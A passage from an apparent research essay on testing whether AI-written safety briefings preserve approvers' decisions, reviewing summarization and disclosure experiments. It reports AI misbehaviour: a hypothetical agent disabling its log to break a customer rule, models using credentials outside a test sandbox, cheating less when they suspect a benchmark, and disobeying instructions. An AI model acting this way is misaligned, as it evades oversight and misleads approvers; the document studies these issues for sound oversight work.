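The limits may be loose, as Darrin and colleagues acknowledge, because they have to hold for every question. A safety briefing could contain more information because it describes the test schedule in detail, yet omit the failed test. The limits also describe how an ideal reader would do on average over many texts. An unintelligible summary can score well if it contains traces of the source that only a computer can detect.

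To check the measure, mutual information, Darrin and colleagues would ideally have given people various tasks to do with the summaries, but they considered this impractical on a large scale. Instead, they ran four classifiers on news articles and their summaries and counted how often the label changed. The classifiers labeled sentiment, emotion, policy area and whether ChatGPT had written the text. Mutual information had a correlation of 0.56 to 0.63 with how well summaries preserved the labels. It did better than ROUGE-L on all four tasks, but BERTScore did slightly better than mutual information on three and clearly better on the fourth. These classification tasks are also very different from an executive's decision about whether to release Tern.

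### When AI readers and people do best with different texts

Language models can at least attempt the approver's task. The finance experiment by Huang and colleagues lets us directly compare three human investors with three AI investors. With morning briefs, all six did best with a version written by a language model. With closing reports, which analyse the day's trading and look ahead to the next morning, the human and AI investors did best with different texts.

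| Investor | Correct with journalists' reports | Correct with AI-written reports (two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.6% | 55.6%, 60.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.6% | 54.4%, 58.3% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 56.9%, 55.2% |
| Person A | 47.6% | 49.0%, 56.7% |
| Person B | 50.8% | 49.4%, 53.5% |
| Person C | 42.2% | 75.0%, 54.2% |

Someone who chose reports by how well the models traded would have picked the journalists' version, but two of the three people did worst with it. Adding more models wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because all three models did best with that version.

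The human figures are unreliable because they rest on few trades. Investors traded only when confident, and the people averaged fewer than four trades per report, while the models made more than eight with the journalists' reports. Luck may explain much of Person C's 75%. The models are also old. Still, the reversal shows that it is risky to assume the text that helps a model most will also help people most.

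Huang and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion and propose models as standard evaluators. They argue that people's results are noisy and hard to repeat because people differ in expertise, bias and appetite for risk, whereas a model with fixed settings can give the same answer every time. But approvers differ in the same ways, and the test should find briefings that mislead only the less expert ones. A model's consistent answers don't help with that if the model reads differently from those approvers.

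### Can a model learn to predict what people will decide?

One remedy is to train the substitute on human decisions. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, using a task in which people judged whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. Each post came with AI-written hints about what to look for. Over four months, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions, 51.3% of which were correct.

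Shu and colleagues trained a simulator to predict, from a post and its hints, what share of people would answer "AI". For comparison, they prompted the language model Qwen 3.6 to act as a human participant, collected the same number of decisions, and trained a second simulator on those. Qwen's answers were right 76.4% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model could already recognise AI writing and couldn't avoid using that ability. Similarly, an AI reader asked to play an executive could notice gaps in a briefing that a real executive would miss.

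Shu and colleagues then used each simulator to train a model to write better hints, and tested the hints on new volunteers. People were right 63.8% of the time with hints from the model trained on human decisions, 55.2% with hints from the one trained on pretend decisions, and 50.2% with no hints.

Even the better simulator was only roughly accurate on individual texts. Given two sets of hints for the same post, it identified the more helpful set 64.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Part of the error comes from the human data, since each set had only about four decisions. The simulator was more accurate on averages. Across four kinds of hints and both kinds of post, its predictions of the share of people who would answer "human" were off by an average of 4.5 points. But for hints written by the model trained to score well with the simulator, it predicted 71.2% accuracy and people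 achieved 63.7%. An error of 7.5 points would be three-quarters of a 10-point equivalence margin.

The training data contained 21,263 decisions. Collecting that many on safety briefings, at half an hour each, would take more than 10,600 hours, nearly four times as long as the human test the training was meant to avoid. A smaller set might be enough, but nobody has shown how small it could be.

Simulated participants have a mixed record in other research too. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to replace people with language models in behavioural experiments. In the largest comparison, covering 156 published studies, models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. AI readers with that tendency would decide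 differently on the briefing than on the full evidence where human readers would not, so good briefings would fail the test. Models' answers also tend to vary less than people's, which makes an experiment look more precise than it is.

Estimates based on AI readers can be wrong even when the AI's overall accuracy is high. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model's labels matched the human ones 90% of the time, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are more common in one group than the other. If an AI reader imitates people well when it has the full evidence and badly when it has the briefing, its errors distort the comparison between the two, which is what the test measures.

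### Uses that the evidence supports

The safest way to use models is to pilot the experiment with them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes having models answer a draft study, then reading their reasoning to see whether they understood each question as intended. Northfield's team could find out in an afternoon that "release this month" is ambiguous, before 160 people spend a day on the study.

AI readers can also screen briefings. The team could have a model decide about Tern ten times from the briefing and ten times from the full pack. The repeats are needed because models sometimes change their decisions after just rereading the source, as Lee and colleagues found. If the decisions from the briefing and the full pack differ, the team can ask the model which pages changed its decision, and a person can read those pages in a few minutes. A false alarm takes little time to check, and a real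 one may save the team from spending hundreds of hours on a briefing with an obvious omission. If the AI readers find no difference, the briefing still needs the human test, since they may have supplied the missing information from their training.

Before relying on AI readers to screen briefings, the team should test them on an experiment that people have already completed. In Northfield's results, the planted flaws lowered people's approval by 60 points with the full evidence and 15 with the briefings. If AI readers' approval on the same documents falls by 60 points with the full evidence and 50 with the briefings, they are detecting signs in the briefings that most people miss, so they would pass briefings that mislead people. The packs for this check should be unpublished, because the model's training data may include published packs and their answers.

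A third use is to combine the two kinds of reader in one estimate. Hullman and colleagues describe a method called prediction-powered inference, which corrects the human average with AI predictions:

$$\hat\theta = \bar{Y} - \lambda\,\left(\bar{f}_{\text{shared}} - \bar{f}_{\text{AI only}}\right)$$

Ȳ is the average human decision, and the other two terms average the AI's predictions over the cases that people judged and over a much larger set that only the AI judged. The weight λ is larger when the AI predicts people's decisions well. Suppose people approve 70% of the cases they judge, while the AI predicts 80% approval for those cases and 76% for the larger set. People probably got cases slightly easier to approve than average, so with λ at 0.5 the estimate becomes 70 − 0.5 × 4 = 68%. The AI's tendency to approve too often cancels out because it affects both of the AI's averages.

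Adding AI predictions to human judgments has so far brought only a small gain. In one study of moral dilemmas, 100,000 AI predictions made 10,000 human decisions as informative as 11,275 at most, and the gain in two social surveys was up to 14%. A similar gain would reduce Northfield's requirement from 275 judgments per group to about 244. Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have collected enough human data to correct the AI would be just as happy using the human data alone. Researchers might well be if the AI reduces the requirement by only about 31 judgments per group.

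## Which omissions matter to the decision

A five-page briefing on a 180-page pack leaves out almost everything, and the approver would not need most of it. An omission is decision-relevant if restoring the missing item would change readers' decisions by more than the equivalence margin. For example, if the margin is 10 points and approval falls from 82% to 30% once the briefing mentions that Tern switches off its activity log, leaving that out is a decision-relevant omission. The name of the company that hosted the tests could almost certainly be left out without changing decisions by that much. This strict definition misses some omissions that an approver would care about, but an experiment can determine whether an omission meets it.

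### The add-back test

The experiment, called an add-back test, randomly assigns readers to three versions of the same briefing:

1. The original briefing.
2. The briefing with the omitted item restored.
3. The briefing with a neutral item of the same length in the same place, such as a sentence on how many machines ran the tests.

The third version is the control, because any extra sentence makes a briefing look more thorough, pushes other material down the page and takes up some of the reader's hour. Suppose 85% of readers approve Tern from the original, 82% with the neutral item and 30% with the log finding. The finding's effect is then 52 points, the difference between the last two figures. With 275 readers per version, the 90% interval runs from 46 to 58 points, entirely beyond the margin. If the effect were only 12 points, the interval would run from 6 to 18 and the team couldn't say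 whether the omission was decision-relevant.

Three groups of 275 readers would take about 410 hours, compared with 2,900 for the main experiment, because nobody has to read the full pack. But the team needs to know what to restore. If it has already run the main experiment, it can start with the reasons full-evidence readers gave for refusing.

The wording of the restored item can determine the result. For example, "Logging was inactive during six tasks" and "Tern disabled its log, broke a customer's rule and switched the log back on" describe the same events. Readers respond to tone even when nothing is missing. The team should therefore copy a sentence from the pack where it can, and otherwise test two wordings.

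### A trial that restored the limitations

Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, ran something close to an add-back test in medicine. A systematic review pools the studies on a treatment, and many doctors read only its abstract. The team made two versions of 30 abstracts that favoured the treatment, one with a limitations section of at most two sentences, based on the full review, and one without. Nine of the original abstracts already mentioned limitations, which the team deleted from the version without the section.

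The readers were 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials. Each read one abstract, with or without its limitations section, and rated their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. Confidence averaged 4.4 with the limitations and 4.6 without them, a difference of 0.2 (95% interval −0.4 to 0.7). The two groups also gave similar answers about the treatment's benefit and its likely influence on their own practice.

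This non-significant result is stronger evidence than most, because Yavchitz and colleagues designed the trial to detect a one-point difference in readers' confidence, and the interval excludes a difference that large in either direction. They suggest that the readers' expertise may explain the result. About half had written a systematic review, so they probably knew the usual weaknesses, and their confidence was low with either version. The limitations were also neutrally worded, and the abstracts' favourable conclusions stayed the same.

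The trial measured confidence, and readers did not have to decide whether to treat a patient. The control version had no filler text to match the added length, so if a longer abstract looked more careful and raised confidence while the limitations lowered it, the two effects could have cancelled out. Since only five people read each version of each abstract, one or two of the 30 limitations sections might have mattered a great deal without affecting the average much.

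The sections mostly reported problems that an expert would expect, such as small samples or the tendency of journals to publish favourable results. A general caveat in a safety briefing, for example that no test can cover every use of a model, may make just as little difference to experienced approvers. A specific bad result is more likely to affect their decision, because they can't guess it.

### Findings that matter only together

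Restoring omitted items one at a time can miss a serious omission. Suppose an approver refuses any model with more than a 5% risk of serious harm, and estimates the risk at 1% from the briefing. The briefing omits two independent findings that each triple the odds of harm. Restoring either one raises the risk to 2.9%, and the approver still approves. Restoring both raises it to 8.3%, and the approver refuses. Neither finding is decision-relevant by the strict definition, even though omitting both changes the decision.

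The team can't test every combination, since 20 omitted items make 190 pairs and more than a million sets. It could instead restore a random half of the 20 items for each reader. With 800 readers, about 400 would see any given item and about 190 would see both items in any given pair. Some pairs would seem to matter by chance, so the team would have to repeat the test with new readers for the pairs that stood out.

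Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A summary that reports this drop should also report that the model was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

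An approver who read only the first fact would probably see a large improvement. The second raises the possibility that the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test. There is some evidence of this effect in Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model sold with stricter safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) found that Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in a test environment that tempts models to cheat. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

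The full evidence may not settle the question either. Anthropic also used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to look for signs that the model was aware of being tested but did not say so. In 43% of the audit transcripts, such awareness appeared to influence something Mythos 5.2 did, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company's system card gives little or no estimate of how, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

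Nobody has tested how a briefing with only the 3.1% figure affects readers' decisions. A suitable experiment would compare four versions of the briefing, one with neither fact, one with each fact alone, and one with both. The suspicion might lower approval by 2 points in a briefing that omits the sandbox result and by 15 points in one that includes the 3.1% figure, because it gives readers a reason to doubt a figure they would otherwise rely on. If so, adding a true and reassuring result to a briefing would make a previously harmless omission harmful. But experienced approvers may already discount such figures, as the clinicians may have done, so the extra sentence might change nothing.

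### Changes that the approval rate does not reveal

An omitted item may not affect whether readers approve a system, but it may change their conditions or risk estimates. Readers who learn that Tern fails on old Windows servers might still approve it but exclude customers who have them. If an add-back test records only approvals, this item would look irrelevant, so the team should also apply the margin to conditions and risk estimates.

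Opposite reactions can also cancel out. If a briefing adds that Tern refused a customer's instruction to delete backups, some readers will admire its caution and others will worry about an agent that disobeys. If 10% of readers switch each way, the approval rate doesn't change. Comparing readers by profession or attitude to risk may reveal the split.

Readers with different risk thresholds also need different facts. A finding that raises the estimated risk from 1% to 3% matters to an approver who refuses above 2% but not to one who refuses above 5%. A finding that raises it from 3% to 6% matters only to the second approver, because the first would have refused already. The team should therefore report the add-back results separately for cautious and tolerant readers.

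### What securities law counts as material

In US securities cases, courts have long had to decide which omissions from a short document matter to people who rely on it when voting. The U.S. Supreme Court case *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976) concerned a proxy statement, which a company sends to shareholders before a vote. TSC's shareholders were voting on whether to sell the company's assets to National Industries, which already owned 34% of TSC and had placed five of its ten directors.

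The statement cited an investment bank's opinion that the offer was fair, in part because it was worth substantially more than the market price of TSC's shares. Part of the payment was in warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. The statement omitted that the bank had valued the warrants at about $3.50, while they were trading at $5.25. By one calculation, using the lower value cut the premium on TSC's common shares from 22% to 2%. The companies used earlier share prices and put it at 14%.

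The Court held that a missing fact is material if there is "a substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would consider it important to their vote. A shareholder who sues does not have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote. The Court wrote that judges would ideally determine whether shareholders would have approved the deal if the fact had been included, but nobody can know that with certainty afterwards. Since management controls what goes into the statement, the Court resolved such doubts in favour of shareholders. It did not find the bank's valuation so obviously important that a judge could rule on it without a trial. In *Basic v Levinson*, the Court later adopted the same standard for securities fraud.

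An add-back test can estimate, before the real decision, whether an omission would change it, which the Court thought impossible to establish afterwards. But the legal standard covers omissions that the strict definition misses. Anthropic's four-page summary of its September system card leaves out the disagreement among the chemists. Including it might not change a single approval, but a sensible approver would probably want to weigh it, which is enough under the legal standard. The standard also allows for combinations of omissions, because a fact matters if it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information, and the Court considered some of TSC's omissions both separately and together.

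The strict definition can also count too many omissions, because it includes any information that influences readers, whether or not it should. If the briefing adds that Tern once insulted a tester, approval might fall by 12 points, even though the insult is unrelated to the harms in the release policy and a reasonable approver would ignore it. Before calling such an omission harmful, the team should check whether experts react to the information in the same way.

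The Supreme Court also warned that the lower court had set the standard too low by counting any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. It reasoned that managers afraid of being sued under that rule could bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". Briefing writers face a similar temptation, because nobody blames them for a fact they included, even if the approver never read that far. The legal standard is more useful for writers because they can't run an experiment on every fact, while the strict definition is better for testers because they need a result that other people can check.

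### What an omission costs

Counting changed decisions treats them all as equally serious. To weigh them by consequence, suppose that approving a model is worth 1 if it is safe and −50 if it is not, and that refusing is worth 0. If the probability of harm is r, approval is worth

$$(1-r) - 50r = 1 - 51r$$

on average, so the approver should refuse when r is above 1/51, or about 2%. Most packs imply a risk of 1%, and approving them is worth 0.49 each. One pack in 20 contains a finding that raises the risk to 10%, which makes approval worth −4.1. If the briefing reports the finding, the approver refuses and gets 0. If the briefings always omit it, all the packs look alike, with an average risk of 1.45%, and the approver approves every one. The omission costs

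$$\frac{1}{20} \times 4.1 = 0.205$$

per pack on average. With complete briefings, the decisions would have been worth 0.466 per pack, so this one omission destroys 44% of their value.

It changes only 5% of decisions, however, and would pass a test with a 10-point margin on the overall approval rate. Other omissions make the mismatch clearer:

| Packs with the finding | Risk with the finding | Decisions changed | Cost per pack |
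|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.9% | None | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 2.5% | 50% | 0.138 |
| 1 in 20 | 10% | 5% | 0.205 |
| 1 in 200 | 60% | 0.5% | 0.148 |

Omitting the finding in the last row causes a slightly larger loss than omitting the one in the second row, even though it changes only one decision in 200, a hundredth as many. The team would probably never come across this finding in an experiment on ordinary packs, so they would have to plant it.

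These losses assume that every approver acts on the finding. If it lowers approval by only 60 points, as the planted flaws did among Northfield's full-evidence readers, omitting the 1-in-20 finding causes a loss of 0.123. The losses depend far more on how bad it is to approve an unsafe model. If that is valued at −10 instead of −50, the loss from the same omission falls from 0.205 to 0.005. Experimenters can ask the approver for this value or report the losses for several values, but they shouldn't choose it themselves.

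Omitting good news also loses value, though usually less. Suppose most packs imply a risk of 3%, so the approver refuses them, but one pack in 20 includes a successful repair that lowers the risk to 0.5%. Approving that pack would be worth 0.745. If the summary leaves out the repair, the approver refuses that pack too, which loses an average of 0.037 per pack.

### Finding the omissions worth testing

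A pack contains thousands of facts, and the team can restore only a few of them. Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, developed a way to rank omissions in medical summaries with a language model. The summaries covered conversations between patients and doctors, who use such notes to work out what might be wrong. The method has five steps:

1. List the facts in the conversation.
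2. Mark each fact that the summary leaves out, even partly.
3. List up to ten possible diagnoses, based on the whole conversation.
4. Give each omitted fact an importance score of 1 (critical), 0.5 (important) or 0.1 (other).
5. Group the facts that support or count against a diagnosis for the same underlying reason. A fact in a group of n gets a uniqueness score of 1/n.

Each omitted fact counts at the higher of its importance score and its best uniqueness score, and the summary's total is the sum over all the omissions:

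$$\sum_{f \in \text{omissions}} \max\left(i_f,\, u_f^0, \ldots, u_f^k\right)$$

In one example, a 49-year-old woman complained of fatigue and dizziness. The summary left out her low haemoglobin, which scored 1, and her recent trip to Vermont, which scored 0.1. Schumacher and colleagues point out that the trip could be critical if a doctor suspected Lyme disease. The uniqueness score is meant to protect a fact that is the only sign of an unlikely diagnosis.

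Three doctors checked 330 facts. They agreed with the model 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors saw the model's rating and could leave it unchanged. For summaries by GPT-4, the omission scores had almost no correlation with ROUGE (0.003), so ROUGE scores would not have identified the summaries with the worst omissions. GPT-4 left out 3.7 facts per summary and Llama 2 left out 9.8, but the average importance score of an omitted fact was about 0.65 for both.

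Northfield's team could replace the diagnoses with ways Tern might cause harm. If four test results all suggest that Tern hides its actions, each has a uniqueness score of 0.25, and a result that is the only sign of some other danger scores 1. The ranking would help the team choose items for an add-back test but couldn't replace the test. Schumacher and colleagues had the model rate each fact's importance and did not check whether restoring the fact changed a diagnosis. The weights are also rough, since ten trivial omissions count as much as one critical one, and two facts that are alarming only in combination may both get low scores.

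The team also has to decide when a briefing has reported a finding well enough. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, wrote rules for a similar problem in the oversight of AI agents that work for long periods on their own. They collected 100 real coding sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. Eight language models read each session up to that point and named the decision that the user most needed to check. Two other models then compared each answer with a reference that people had reviewed:

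- **Equivalent** (score 1): the answer describes the same decision and the same practical impact, and asks the user to settle the same choice. The wording can differ.
- **Partial** (0.5): it identifies the same decision or a necessary part of it, but something is missing.
- **Different** (0): it concerns another decision or contradicts the reference on an important point. Mentioning the same file or topic earns nothing.

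By these rules, a briefing that says "Tern switched off its log in six tasks" would be scored as partial, because it leaves out that Tern broke a customer's rule while the log was off. One that says only "Tern's log had gaps in six tasks" would score 0, because it also leaves out that Tern switched the log off. A word search for "log" would count both briefings as reporting the finding.

Sun and colleagues also divided the decisions into those an agent must disclose and those worth disclosing. An agent must disclose a decision if it would probably change the user's choice, breaks an explicit constraint, changes the meaning of the task or risks substantial rework. Like the Supreme Court, they did not require that the user's choice would change. Decisions worth disclosing are lower-risk and easier to reverse but still affect things like cost or quality.

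Models are not yet reliable at this kind of screening. None of the eight averaged more than 0.52 on the equivalence scale. In a separate test, Sun and colleagues mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not. Using the team's own tool for organising the evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the sessions with such a decision and 84% of those without, while GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%. If these rates held for 200 facts missing from a briefing, ten of which the approver needed, Luna would find nine of the ten but also flag 160 facts the approver didn't need. GLM-5.3 would flag only about 30 unnecessary facts but miss four or five of the ten.

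## What experiments with human readers have found

Researchers in several fields have compared readers of a short text with readers of the full one, though usually the full text was a few pages long and the decision took minutes. The short texts generally saved time, and on average their readers did about as well as readers of the full text. In one 2026 experiment, though, the average hid a large rise in wrong approvals. All the cases below come from outside AI safety except the last, which wasn't an experiment.

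### Similar results in less time

*The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) describes a US government test, completed in May 1998, of 16 summarization programs. The readers were 51 professional information analysts. In one task, 21 of them decided whether each document was relevant to a given topic, much as they would when searching an archive. Most of the documents were news stories, between 300 and 2,700 words long. The analysts saw some in full and others only as a summary tailored to the topic, without being told which was which.

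| What the analysts read | Seconds per decision | F-score | Relevant documents missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 58.9 | 0.67 | 41% |
| Summary of any length | 33.1 | 0.64 | 44% |
| Summary at 10% of full length | 19.8 | 0.53 | 56% |
| First 10% of the document | 23.2 | 0.42 | 69% |

The F-score reflects both how many of the documents an analyst called relevant were relevant and how many of the relevant documents the analyst found. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong judgments. Summaries of unrestricted length, some as short as 17% of the original, nearly halved the time per decision, and the loss of accuracy was not significant.

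Mani and colleagues overstate this result when they say it "established definitively" that automatic summaries are very effective for judging relevance. Two F-scores had to differ by more than 0.10 for the difference to be significant, so a measured loss of 0.03 is compatible with a true loss of up to 0.13, almost as large as the significant loss of 0.14 with the 10% summaries. Each analyst also judged only 20 documents in full, compared with 960 summaries.

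In another task, analysts assigned each document to one of five topics or to none, this time from general summaries. Summaries at 10% of full length cut the time from 43 to 25 seconds, but longer summaries saved no time. With the 10% summaries, the F-score fell from 0.50 to 0.43, which was again not a significant loss.

For a safety briefing, the kind of error readers make matters more than how many they make on average. In the relevance task, analysts who read shorter texts missed more relevant documents but did not accept more irrelevant ones. If a summary didn't mention the topic, they presumably concluded that the document didn't either. An approver whose briefing doesn't mention a serious flaw could easily conclude that the full evidence doesn't show one.

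The readers were professional analysts doing a version of their own job, which was true in few of the other experiments. But they spent a minute or less on each decision. Their decisions were scored against relevance judgments from an earlier project, and the analysts often disagreed with each other. Pairs who read the full text agreed 69% of the time, and all 14 analysts in that part of the study agreed on only 17% of the documents. Hobson and colleagues later avoided this problem by comparing each reader's decisions from summaries with that reader's own decisions from the full text.

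Investors have to weigh several kinds of information at once, so their choices are closer to an approver's. *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2011) tested a two-to-four-page summary of a fund's prospectus. US regulators had proposed letting funds send out this summary instead of the full prospectus, which can run to hundreds of pages. In February 2008, 186 Harvard administrative and technical staff divided an imaginary $100,000 among four stock funds and another $100,000 among four bond funds. Each would be paid 0.1% of the final value of one portfolio, or about $100.

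The researchers randomly gave 62 people the full prospectuses, 62 the summaries, and 62 the summaries with the full prospectuses on request. Very few people in the last group asked for a full prospectus, so the researchers combined the two summary groups. Readers of summaries took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 31.2 for readers of full prospectuses. The two groups' portfolios did not differ significantly in fees, past returns or diversification. The groups were also about equally confident in their choices.

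This looks like decision equivalence, but Beshears and colleagues did not set a margin, and their results do not rule out a difference that investors might care about. Among people choosing stock funds for a year, those with summaries picked funds with total fees 0.31 percentage points higher. The 90% interval for that difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.69, so the summaries could have added almost $700 in fees on a $100,000 portfolio or made no difference.

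The full-prospectus group also can't have read much of the eight prospectuses they were given. At two minutes a page, 31 minutes is enough for about 15 pages. Both groups said they relied mainly on past performance and the funds' investment objectives, which are in both documents. If everyone looked up the same few facts and ignored the rest, the groups' similar choices are little evidence about whether the summary left out something important. A group that saw only the names of the funds would have helped show how much either document influenced people.

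Both groups also made the same expensive mistake, so the summary neither caused nor prevented it. Many of the funds took a sales charge when an investor bought or sold. Half the participants were investing for only one month, too short a time for a better fund to earn back a higher charge, so they should have chosen the funds with the lowest charges. Instead, they chose funds that charged 3% on average, 2 percentage points more than the cheapest choice available. To justify that, their funds would have had to outperform the cheapest ones by about 24 percentage points a year.

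The researchers made errors in the summaries of two of the 20 funds, so they dropped 125 of the 314 people they had recruited. They dropped three more to keep the groups balanced. Including everyone did not change the conclusions.

Other summaries of the same kind of product may have a different effect. Beshears and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Kozup, Howlett and Pagano in which summary information made people more sensitive to a fund's past performance. The summaries in that experiment were much shorter and emphasized how each fund compared with similar ones, and the participants rated fictional funds with no money at stake. Given these differences, the two experiments don't contradict each other, but neither result would automatically apply to a third format.

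### When an AI writes what people read

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing approvals based on the full evidence with approvals based on an AI's account of it. The researchers asked 162 online workers to accept or reject 15 answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of them were plausible but false answers that the researchers had a model write.

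The researchers randomly divided the workers into three groups of 54. One group could check the answers against the full article, another against the three paragraphs that best matched each answer, and the last against an explanation by a language model that had read the article.

| What people could check | Seconds per correct judgment | Judgments correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
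|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers each group saw were wrong. People with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. Irons and colleagues also found that the explanation group was significantly worse at spotting wrong answers. Yet its overall accuracy was only 5 points lower, which was not a significant difference, because it rejected hardly any correct answers. A team that compared only overall accuracy would have concluded that the explanation did little harm.

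Average confidence was 4.1 or 4.2 out of 5 in every group, so asking people how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. But people given the explanation trusted the AI that had produced the answers more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 in the full-article group.

The explanation differed from an ordinary summary because the researchers had told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. Participants had read that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it was correct or not. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when readers mistake one-sided arguments for a neutral check. A safety briefing from a company that wants to release its model carries a similar risk, but one from a model told to look for problems might do much better.

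The three paragraphs, which kept the article's own words, did not have this effect. Their readers accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than readers of the full article, but also rejected more of the correct ones. This is some reason to quote the evidence in a briefing rather than describe it. But the paragraphs seemed to work less well for answers that drew on several parts of the article, and the explanation did most of its harm on those answers too. This matters because a decision to release a model draws on nearly everything in the pack.

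The participants were members of the public who spent about 17 minutes on the task and had no stake in the answers. Irons and colleagues replaced those who had barely opened the material. That makes sense for studying how people use an explanation, but real approvers who don't read the material still make decisions.

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a model-written summary of a review than after reading the original. If half would have bought it after reading the original, about 66% would buy it after reading the summary. That 16-point difference is well outside a 10-point equivalence margin.

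The researchers' tests of five families of models suggest a reason. On average, the models changed the sentiment of the source in 26% of cases. In 10% of cases they favoured material from early in the prompt, which would be a problem for a briefing if the decisive result came late in the evidence.

This experiment, like a test of a safety briefing, compared people's decisions about the same thing after they read either the source or an AI's summary of it. But a shopper reading one review has far less to weigh than an approver. The size of the effect must also depend on which summaries people read, since about three-quarters of the models' output kept the sentiment of the source. The result therefore doesn't show that AI summaries in general raise approval by a third.

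Neither experiment involved officials with a duty to decide, like those at the Home Office who read AI summaries of asylum interviews.

### When readers can open the evidence

Executives can usually open the evidence behind a briefing, but this helps only if they do. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found that people often open the evidence when it is easy. The study showed 208 online workers eight claims, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two short excerpts of evidence that opened with a click. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

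Of the 208 people, 64% opened both excerpts for every claim, and only three never opened any. In early trials without a time limit, volunteers had focused so much on the evidence that they often ignored the AI, which is partly why the researchers changed the task.

In a randomized experiment, seeing an AI's explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. Without an explanation, 83% of people opened all of it, compared with 55% and 57% of those shown one of two kinds of explanation. But people shown an explanation didn't use the AI's wrong verdicts significantly more often. They used 32% or 39% of them, depending on the kind of explanation, compared with 36% for people shown none. The explanations referred to specific parts of the evidence, and some participants said they had noticed mistakes by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

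Everyone in the experiment could open the evidence, so the experiment can't show how people would have decided without it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that the same 208 people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, compared with 64% when they hadn't. The evidence may have made them more critical, but people who already distrusted the AI used the evidence more, so distrust could explain both the reading and the disagreement. More disagreement also isn't always an improvement, since half of the AI's verdicts were right.

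Opening an excerpt of a few sentences takes much less effort than looking through 180 pages, but even a link seems to deter many people. *Show me the evidence* cites earlier studies in which only 10 to 28% of people clicked on an AI's sources. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports a user study of chatbots that cite references. With every system, people clicked on references or hovered over them less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still high. The investors who hardly ever asked for the full prospectus fit the same pattern, even though they had money at stake.

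People may rely less on the sources when they have better summaries. In *Do Summaries Help?* (McKeown, Passonneau and colleagues, 2005), 45 people wrote reports on four news topics, with 30 minutes and about 40 articles for each. Some had only the headlines and articles. Others also had one-sentence summaries, longer summaries by a program called Newsblaster, or summaries by hired writers. Participants noted where they found each fact. Those with one-sentence summaries took 8% of their facts from them, compared with 17% for Newsblaster summaries and 27% for summaries by hired writers.

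McKeown and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 1 by how many important facts it contained. The average was 0.39 with articles alone, 0.40 with one-sentence summaries, and 0.44 with either kind of longer summary. These differences were not significant. When they dropped the topic that participants had found hardest, a Middle East peace plan, the advantage of Newsblaster over articles alone became significant. Dropping it was sensible because the articles on that topic contained few answers, but they decided to do so after seeing the scores. The study is better evidence about how people use summaries than about whether summaries improve their reports.

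The task in *Extrinsic Summarization Evaluation* (Murray, Kleinbauer and colleagues, 2009) was more like an approver's, because the answer was scattered through the records and participants had to understand reasons as well as facts. Fifty people had 45 minutes with the records of four meetings in which a team designed a remote control. They had to explain how the team decided to separate the common functions from the rare ones, which alternatives it rejected, and why. Everyone could open the transcripts and recordings, but each group of ten had a different aid for navigating them. Judges then counted how many key points each person found.

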